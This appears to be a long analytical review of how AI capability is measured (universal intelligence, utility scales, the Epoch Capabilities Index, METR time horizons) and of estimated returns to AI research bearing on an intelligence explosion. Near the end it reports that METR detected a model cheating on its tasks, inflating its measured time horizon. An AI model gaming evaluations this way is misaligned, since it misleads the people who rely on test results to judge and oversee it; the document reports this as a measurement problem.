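Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that simple environments dominate the measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but he argues that performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. A single environment of 101 bits has a weight of less than one part in 10³⁰. Because all the weights have a finite sum, the environments beyond some level of complexity hardly count, even together. An agent that had mastered everything up to that level would have an almost perfect score, and mastering far more complex environments would barely raise it.

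The environments must be weighted unequally, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Equal weights would not necessarily help in a finite world either. When Hibbard (2008) adapted the measure to finite machines, he obtained a No Free Lunch result, in which no agent does better than any other on average.

A better reply to Alexander's objection is that simple environments can be hard. The rules of Go fit into a short program, but playing well is hard, so an agent could need great ability to do well in all the simple environments. Legg and Hutter make the converse point, that complex environments can be easy, with the example of a very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the weights still don't track difficulty. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*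 (2013) criticizes the measure for this reason, and adds that a very intelligent agent might do worse than less intelligent ones on some problems.

Alexander instead proposes an election in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward there. An ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic, determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. This method can rank agents without letting a handful of simple environments decide the result, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down a concrete example of the kind of ultrafilter it needs. The method also doesn't measure how much better one agent is than another, so it can't show whether successive gains are shrinking.

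### Resources and learning

Universal intelligence does not count the computation an agent uses. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object that two agents with identical actions get identical scores even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice. Legg and Hutter left resources out on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They treat efficiency as important but separate from intelligence.

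For practical tests, Schaul and colleagues propose giving every agent the same time budget and measuring its average reward. They reject dividing reward by the time used, because an agent could then score highly by acting randomly and extremely fast. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) treats an algorithm and its hardware as a single system, and measures it on a finite list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. This score also has a ceiling, but the energy needed to reach a given score can keep falling long after the score has stopped rising.

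In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, rather than skill itself. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or training data, so high skill alone doesn't show that the system could handle something new. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

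Total reward combines learning speed with final skill. Legg and Hutter can reply that their measure already favours fast learners, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way, but a slow learner can still overtake a fast one if it ends up more skilled. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Total reward also doesn't distinguish knowledge an agent has learned from knowledge its designers built in. Leike and Hutter's table of AIXI's actions would have nearly the highest possible universal intelligence, but almost none on Chollet's definition, because all of its skill was there from the start.

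Whether capability levels off can therefore depend on which of the two definitions is used. Systems might stop becoming more efficient learners but keep gaining skill from more data, or they might reach maximum skill at every available task but continue to need fewer examples to learn. Chollet has since argued that learning efficiency has an optimal limit, so his own scale may also have a maximum.

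### Utilities have no natural unit

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles follow a few rules of consistency acts as if they maximize expected utility. But their theorem doesn't determine the zero point or the unit of the utility scale. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains, adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every choice the same. This means that only ratios between differences in utility are meaningful.

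A utility scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so utility can show whether returns are diminishing but not the percentage by which outcomes improve. Suppose three successive AI systems bring their owner outcomes with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying by 10 and adding 5 gives an equally valid scale, with utilities of 5, 11 and 14. The second gain is half the first on both scales, so the owner's returns are diminishing. But the third outcome is 50% better than the second on one scale and 27% better on the other, so the percentage is meaningless. Growth models work with percentage gains, so they can't use utility as a measure of capability unless someone first fixes a zero.

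The sizes of utility gains can't be compared across agents. If one agent's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's from 6 to 9, the second hasn't necessarily gained more. Two owners may also rank the same outcomes identically but differ in how much risk they accept. The more cautious owner's utility will flatten sooner, so a plateau in utility can come from an owner's attitude to risk.

As Hibbard notes, an agent scored by its own utility function could do well simply because that function contains high numbers. Legg and Hutter avoid this part of the problem by using rewards that come from the environment, so all agents in an environment face the same scale and their rewards can be compared. But someone still has to decide that full reward for pressing the right button equals full reward for winning at chess. Halving all the rewards in one environment has the same effect as halving that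 environment's weight.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to combine utility with optimization power by measuring every outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. The result doesn't depend on the zero and unit of the utility scale, but adding a catastrophe that never happens to the list of outcomes can make an agent's optimization power arbitrarily small. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

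A more basic objection concerns the use of real numbers for reward. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, so enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that some tasks have rewards without this property. Someone might hold, for instance, that no number of pleasant meals could outweigh one human life. Real numbers can't accurately represent such values, but a generally intelligent agent should be able to handle tasks that involve them. Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning, which trains agents with real-valued rewards, will probably not produce such an agent, and he suggests two ways to alter it.

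The objection is weaker for tasks with finitely many outcomes, because a finite list can always be ranked correctly with real numbers. The numbers can still misrepresent how far apart the outcomes are. If each of a thousand achievements were incomparably better than the last, most of the differences between their rewards would still have to be tiny on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Measures without a top

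Some measures of intelligence have no maximum. Hibbard proposed one in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), where an agent's intelligence is the level of the hardest set of environments it can master. The environments are opponents in a guessing game. In each round the agent predicts whether its opponent will choose 0 or 1, and both know all the earlier rounds. The agent masters an opponent if, after some point, it predicts every choice correctly. Higher levels include opponents with more computing time for each choice.

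For every level, there is an agent that can reach it. The agent goes through a list of all the programs that run within the level's time limit and uses the first one that fits the opponent's past choices to predict the next choice. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the agent moves on to the next program that fits. Eventually it reaches a program that behaves exactly like the opponent, and after that the agent makes no more mistakes.

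But no computable agent can master every level. An opponent with enough time can simulate the agent, find out what it will predict, and do the opposite. Every computable agent therefore has a finite level, and another agent can always reach a higher one.

Easy environments don't dominate Hibbard's scale, because an agent gets no credit for a level until it has mastered everything in it. But the levels are only ranks, so the distance from level 5 to level 6 has no definite size. The scale can show whether new agents keep reaching new levels, but not whether their gains are shrinking. Computing time also explains much of an agent's rise through the levels. An opponent can simulate the agent and win if it has somewhat more computing time, so an agent must use more and more computation to keep rising. In a second version, for finite machines, Hibbard also includes the number of steps an agent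 needs to pass.

Alexander and Hibbard's *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops variants that still judge an agent by how fast the computing times of the opponents it defeats can grow. The variants replace Hibbard's numbered list of time limits, which Alexander and Hibbard consider somewhat arbitrary. Some use Big-O notation, which compares growth rates while ignoring constant factors. These sort agents into classes instead of giving them numbers, and sometimes neither of two agents ranks above the other. The variants have no upper limit either, because for every computable growth rate there is a faster one. Removing the ceiling this way also removes the equal units needed to measure diminishing returns.

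### What a plateau in utility means

When the expected utility of successive AI systems stops rising, the utilities alone don't show why. The systems may have stopped improving, or they may have reached perfect play, as in tic-tac-toe, or a limit set by chance, as in the coin game. They may also have mastered the environments that make up most of the weight and still be improving in the rest.

Further tests can help show whether a plateau in reward reflects a real limit on capability. Researchers could have newer and older systems compete directly, test both in harder environments, or measure how much time, data and computation each needs to reach the same reward. If the newer systems win, or need half the computation, their capability is rising despite the plateau. If they show no advantage in any of these tests, a real limit becomes much more likely.

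A plateau can still matter to the person whose preferences the utility represents. If it represents them accurately, a plateau means that further capability would bring that person almost nothing more in those environments. The owner of a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, would gain nothing at that game from a more capable one. The same capability could still be useful for another purpose. A system that can no longer improve its results at games may still be getting better at designing its successor.

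## How the choice of scale changes the answer

AI developers report most test results as the percentage of questions or tasks a model gets right. Percentages have a maximum, so the scores of improving models must eventually bunch together near the top. Two other common scales have no maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score, and METR's time horizon expresses success rates as hours of human work. The same models' results can level off as percentages, rise steadily on the ECI and grow exponentially on METR's time horizon.

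### Percentage scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. It saturates when the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. That maximum is often below 100%, because some official answers are wrong. Most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

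Equal gains in percentage points can also have very different value. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, METR (2026) points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One alternative is to count "nines", so that 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. This scale has no upper limit. A model with 99% reliability per step completes a chain of 100 steps without error 37% of the time, while a model with 99.9% reliability does so 90% of the time. For someone who checks every step, the percentage may be the better guide.

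Scores also depend on how much a tester spends on running the model. METR cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved over 15% of its problems with a thousand attempts at each and over 30% with a million. A single percentage describes a model's ability well only if spending more would hardly change the score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the ECI estimates how able each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, and puts both on one scale. Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

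predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which differs between benchmarks, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

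The unit and zero of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary, as they are for utility. Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, as Globaia explains. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 20-point lead doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force progress to look steady. But the spacing of the scores depends on the shape of the assumed curve, and a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

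### Time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

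GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Task length is measured by how long people take, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

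Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their equation, converted to ECI points, implies that each extra point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, so a steady rise in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon.

### Five models on three scales

The table shows Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI scores for five OpenAI models released about four months apart. The two benchmarks are invented. A model needs an ECI of 140 to get half the answers right on the easier benchmark and 160 on the harder one. On both, every four-point increase in ECI doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column applies Ho and colleagues' equation.

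| Model | Release | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | ECI | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 61% | 5% | 142.7 | 1.0 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 77% | 10% | 147.1 | 1.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% | 15% | 150.0 | 3.0 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91% | 24% | 153.3 | 5.0 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 96% | 44% | 158.7 | 11.6 hours |

On the easier benchmark, the gains shrink from 16 points to 5, so a reader who saw only that column would conclude that progress was levelling off. On the harder benchmark, they grow from 5 points to 20. ECI rises by three to five points each time, and the implied horizon grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

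METR's measured horizons are close to the implied ones for GPT-5 (2.3 hours) and GPT-5.2 (5.9 hours), but other models fit less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, lists a horizon of 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 has the higher ECI (156.5 against 155.0). Rescaling can't reverse the order of two models, so this difference must come from measurement error or from the two measures testing different skills.

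### Where the newest models stand

Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Before then, it had risen by 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The trend line predicts 162.0 for that release date, so the record showed neither a slowdown nor a further acceleration on this scale. No model released in the next two months scored higher, but this is little evidence of a slowdown, because the trend rises by only about 1.2 points a month and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166. At the same pace, the record would reach about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

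According to the METR fit that Metavert reports, time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is roughly sevenfold growth a year. The longest measured horizon in that file, from October 2026, is 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. However, METR (2026) reports that on another benchmark, MirrorCode, agents can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks.

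### Weaknesses of both measures

The ECI reduces many skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did better on the images. The index also reflects its benchmarks' emphasis on mathematics and reasoning, and leaves out a model's speed and price. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Scores for past models can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI adds new data and repeats the fit.

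Time horizons are sensitive to the details of the calculation. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's data to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out METR's published tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. Most such choices keep the estimate within its confidence interval, which is 5 to 61 hours for this model.

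The choice of a 50% success threshold also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is about half as long as Claude Opus 4.6's, but its 80% horizon is longer, at 90 minutes compared with 70. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, compares models' success rates with those of humans, which also fall as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate falls no faster than people's, the two curves may never cross, in which case the horizon is infinite. Growth that is exponential under METR's definition can then appear to reach infinity at a finite date, even though the models are the same.

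Cheating can make a measurement of time horizon unreliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. R&D World reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

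Hours of human work may also be the wrong unit for some problems. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that every kind of difficulty, such as the difficulty of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, can sensibly be expressed in working time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with agents, has no finite value once agents outperform people at every level of spending, but the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result is still finite.

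### The MMLU case

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is a cautionary example. It reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 16,000 questions, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. It concludes that AI research has diminishing returns and counts this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

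The falling gains don't support that conclusion, because a model that already scores 90% cannot gain another 16.1 points. On an S-shaped curve, a small gain near the top can require a larger increase in ability than a large gain in the middle. Going from 50% to 66.1% multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by 1.95, while going from 93% to 96.6% multiplies it by 2.14. The ECI trend also more than doubled its pace in late 2024, just as the best models were nearing the top of the MMLU scale.

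Returns to spending may still be diminishing, depending on the scale used to measure capability. For models with the same algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues estimate that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount to a model's ECI score, so returns to compute diminish steeply on that scale. The same estimate implies that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about four times as long, so returns measured by time horizon diminish more gently. If capability were measured by the square of the time horizon, ten times the compute would bring 17 times the capability, and returns would be increasing. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three families of Llama models, but even with better data, the answer would still depend on the choice of scale.

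### What survives a change of scale

The sign of curvature, meaning whether a line on a chart bends up or down, does not survive. If x is a model's capability on one scale and y = f(x) is its capability on another, then

speed of progress in y = f′(x) × speed of progress in x

where f′(x) is the steepness of the conversion at that point. A conversion that gets steeper as x rises can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, and one that gets flatter can do the reverse. To claim that capability is levelling off, a researcher therefore has to explain why equal steps on the chosen scale matter equally for the question at hand. A hospital might choose errors avoided, for instance, and an employer hours of work saved.

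Several other findings don't depend on the scale. If one laboratory reaches a given level six months after another, it is six months behind whatever number the scale assigns to that level. The compute needed to reach a fixed level doesn't depend on the numbering either, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the same on any scale, although it can differ between skills.

A sudden change of pace also holds up when the scale changes. The models just before and just after it are at almost the same level, so f′(x) is almost the same and cancels out of the comparison. A doubling of speed is therefore a doubling on every smooth scale that still registers progress. The rise from 6 to 14 ECI points a year is evidence of this kind. In a report from April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for such a break and found one in ECI and some of the others. According to the forum post *METR Time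 Horizons*, the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to three or four. However, noise can look like a break. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant pace, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Changing the capability scale doesn't change the strength of a complete feedback loop, because the loop starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency and capability is only an intermediate step. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as e^ECI. On that scale, 1% more efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, or 0.065 ECI points. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they roughly estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9%, so 1% more efficiency raises research productivity by about 0.59%. They put the return to research at about 1, which makes the strength of the whole loop about 0.59 as well.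 It would have to exceed 1 for efficiency to accelerate without outside help.

Measuring capability by time horizon gives the same result. The extra 0.065 ECI points lengthen the horizon by about 1.01%, and each 1% of horizon corresponds to 0.58% more research productivity. Multiplying the two again gives 0.59. The first link is much weaker than on the e^ECI scale, and the second is stronger by the same factor.

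This cancellation requires measuring both links on the same scale. A claim that 1% more capability raises research productivity by 0.3% is meaningless without a named scale. A saturated benchmark can't serve as the scale, because further gains in efficiency no longer raise the score, which makes the second link impossible to estimate. The result also applies to acceleration in efficiency, not to acceleration in capability. If efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace while training compute stays fixed, Ho and colleagues' equations imply that the same loop produces a linear rise in ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon.

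## Estimates from the record of past research

Whether a growth model predicts acceleration or fading depends on the figure used for the return to research, and the prediction changes at a value of one. The available estimates come from the history of computer chips, algorithms and AI models, which people developed with little help from AI. Most estimates for AI software are close to one or somewhat above it, with wide margins of error.

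### Two growth rates

The usual method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, where A is efficiency and R is research effort,

percentage change per year in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

The ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β only when the left side is zero, meaning that progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues think this is a reasonable approximation for the past, when algorithms improved smoothly, but they don't expect it to hold if AI changes the pace of research.

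Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has λ and β both equal to 0.5, so its true return is 1, and that its effort and efficiency have both been growing at 0.5. (Growth rates in this section are continuous, so a quantity that doubles every year grows at 0.69 and one that triples grows at 1.10.) If the laboratory raises the growth of its effort to 1.0, efficiency still grows at 0.5 at first, so the measured return drops to 0.5. It recovers to 0.73 after two years and 0.88 after four. Estimates made soon after a burst of hiring are therefore too low, and those made soon after a slowdown in hiring are too high.

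Research effort is also hard to add up, because it combines staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. A company that minimizes its costs spends on each input until an extra dollar would bring the same progress whichever input it went to. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort grows when that input alone grows by 1%.

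### From computer chips to chess programs

Economists began with older industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues summarize the study's evidence as showing that steady progress in such fields has required ever more research effort.

Ideas can become harder to find in a field that still has a high return to research, as happened with chips. Thorstad reports that chip research rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a continuous growth rate of about 0.07 a year. A transistor count that doubles every two years grows at a rate of 0.35, so the return was about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips could have done the research on chips, and factories had posed no limit, progress would have accelerated.

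*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates a return of 0.83 for computer chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gathers estimates for several other fields, most of them from Epoch AI, and Tadepalli lists more recent ones. The table combines these figures, with ranges where the sources give them.

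| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, three estimates | 1.2 (0.4–3.6), 1.26 (0.73–2.09) and 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
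| Computing hardware | about 7 |

The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. Forethought divides the median algorithm's 28% annual improvement on large problems by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. Even the better estimates use the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, which ignores changes in researchers' ability and in the compute available to them.

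Forethought defines the return as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort grows exponentially, the cumulative total grows at the same rate as the yearly amount, so this definition gives the same result as dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of yearly effort.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates upward for two reasons. Most of them measure only how much compute training requires, and leave out gains from fine-tuning and from the software around a model, which multiply the gains from training. They also leave out improvements that let AI do something new. Forethought thinks each omission could make the estimates too low by as much as a factor of two, and its best guess is about 1 to 4.

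Forethought then lowers its range to about 0.5–2 to account for a world where hardware stays fixed. Past researchers had more compute every year, so they could run more experiments and find the easy improvements at each new scale. In Forethought's model, a return of 0.5 makes each doubling of software take twice as long as the one before, while a return of 2 makes each take 29% less time. The adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold of 1.

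### Separate returns for cheaper and abler AI

Tadepalli updated the estimates in October 2026. Because his model requires AI to become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of research tasks, he estimates a return for each.

For cheaper AI, he divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The numerator is a weighted average of four estimates:

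- 1.17 for the fall in inference compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science (half the weight)
- 0.99 for the fall in compute needed to train language models (one sixth)
- 0.92 for the fall in compute needed to train image-recognition models (one sixth)
- 0.09 for the part of progress in language models that does not depend on scale (one sixth)

Used alone, the highest of these would give a return of 1.36 and the lowest 0.10. The return also depends on how research effort, the denominator, is measured. If compute for experiments makes up two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, research effort grows at about 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the return falls to 0.80. Counting compute as well as people can therefore change whether the estimate implies that a loop of this kind accelerates or fades.

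For abler AI, Tadepalli has to estimate how fast the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. No public list of AI research tasks exists that would show this directly, so he uses METR's time horizons:

capability return = (k × software's share of horizon growth × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

= (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The number k measures how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. When k is 1.31, each doubling of AI's time horizon lets it take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, comes from an Epoch AI model because nobody has measured σ for research tasks.

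This return looks well above one, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli estimates k from METR tasks that take people more than four hours, and only 15 tasks with measured times are that long. When he includes tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, which would reduce the return to about 1.4. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may be easier to automate than the rest of research.

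Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The return for cheaper AI was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24%.

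### Can researchers replace compute?

The effect of extra AI labour depends on whether that labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had only 27 yearly observations, covering different years for each company between 2014 and 2024.

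Their method relies on prices. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the price should make little difference. In their model,

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

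Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that measures experiments by their size relative to the company's largest models. If testing an idea requires a training run of nearly full size, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, and estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

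The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both, companies spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on wages. They spent a larger share on compute as it became relatively cheap, which indicates that they were using it to replace researchers and that the two are substitutes. When the input is instead measured in near-frontier experiments, the larger share went to something that had become relatively expensive. Companies apparently could not do without these experiments, which indicates that experiments and researchers are complements.

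Neither result is secure. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate from the version based on raw compute, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The other version has a worse problem with data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in every company and year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect the regression is meant to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would bias the results if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

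If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion on fixed hardware requires only that λ exceed β. If they are complements, Whitfill and Wu show that it would require ideas to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. AI systems could avoid this requirement by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but assume that they never improve, though abundant AI labour might improve them.

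### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between substitutes and complements. They ask how much a more capable model raises total research effort, whatever the mechanism, and compare the answer with the amount that a self-sustaining loop would require:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(compute) > 1

They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, assuming that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in training compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

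No company has published that figure, so Cunningham and colleagues compare models over a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

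The gap looks larger when expressed as uplift. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required research effort to grow by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or about 11.7 (11.0 if the threshold is rounded to 0.15). Staff would have had to become 11 to 12 times as productive, with the full gain carrying over into research.

A gain in labour productivity would not carry over fully to total research effort, because labour is only one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has an elasticity of one-third, quadrupling it raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is only 2.9% per ECI point. The survey answers are also people's own estimates of their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues believe are very likely too high. But such a survey may miss research that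 agents do without any staff.

The threshold is also less reassuring because 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the effect had risen steadily from zero, it would have ended at about 17%, above the threshold, though the discount for labour's share would reduce that to 6%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

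The other is the return to research. Estimates that cover every stage of training, not just the first, suggest that algorithmic efficiency grows between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so even the estimated 9% would exceed it. But tenfold growth fits badly with the other numbers. At 6.5 points per log unit, it would add 15 ECI points a year by itself, slightly more than the whole recent trend of 14, even before counting the growth of training compute. If training compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, the trend would imply only 3.7 points per log unit, and the threshold would return to 13%.

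### Naam's factor of five to ten

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam goes further with the same model, concluding that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same.

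Plausible inputs easily give a factor in this range. If labour's share is one-third, a fourfold uplift leaves the loop 5.3 times too weak, and a twofold uplift, the top of the range that technical workers reported to METR in 2026, leaves it 10.7 times too weak.

A separate calculation based on spending gives a similar result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older data that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies of a model. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to AI labour. Nobody outside the companies knows this share. If it were 10%, each point would add 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop would be five to ten times too weak. If a point is worth 30% more copies, the share would have to exceed half to reach the threshold. If a point is worth only 15% more, even a laboratory that spent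 its whole research budget on AI labour would fall just short.

Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Whether this shows diminishing returns depends on how capability is measured, since the same growth in compute produces a steady rise in ECI but exponential growth in the time horizon.

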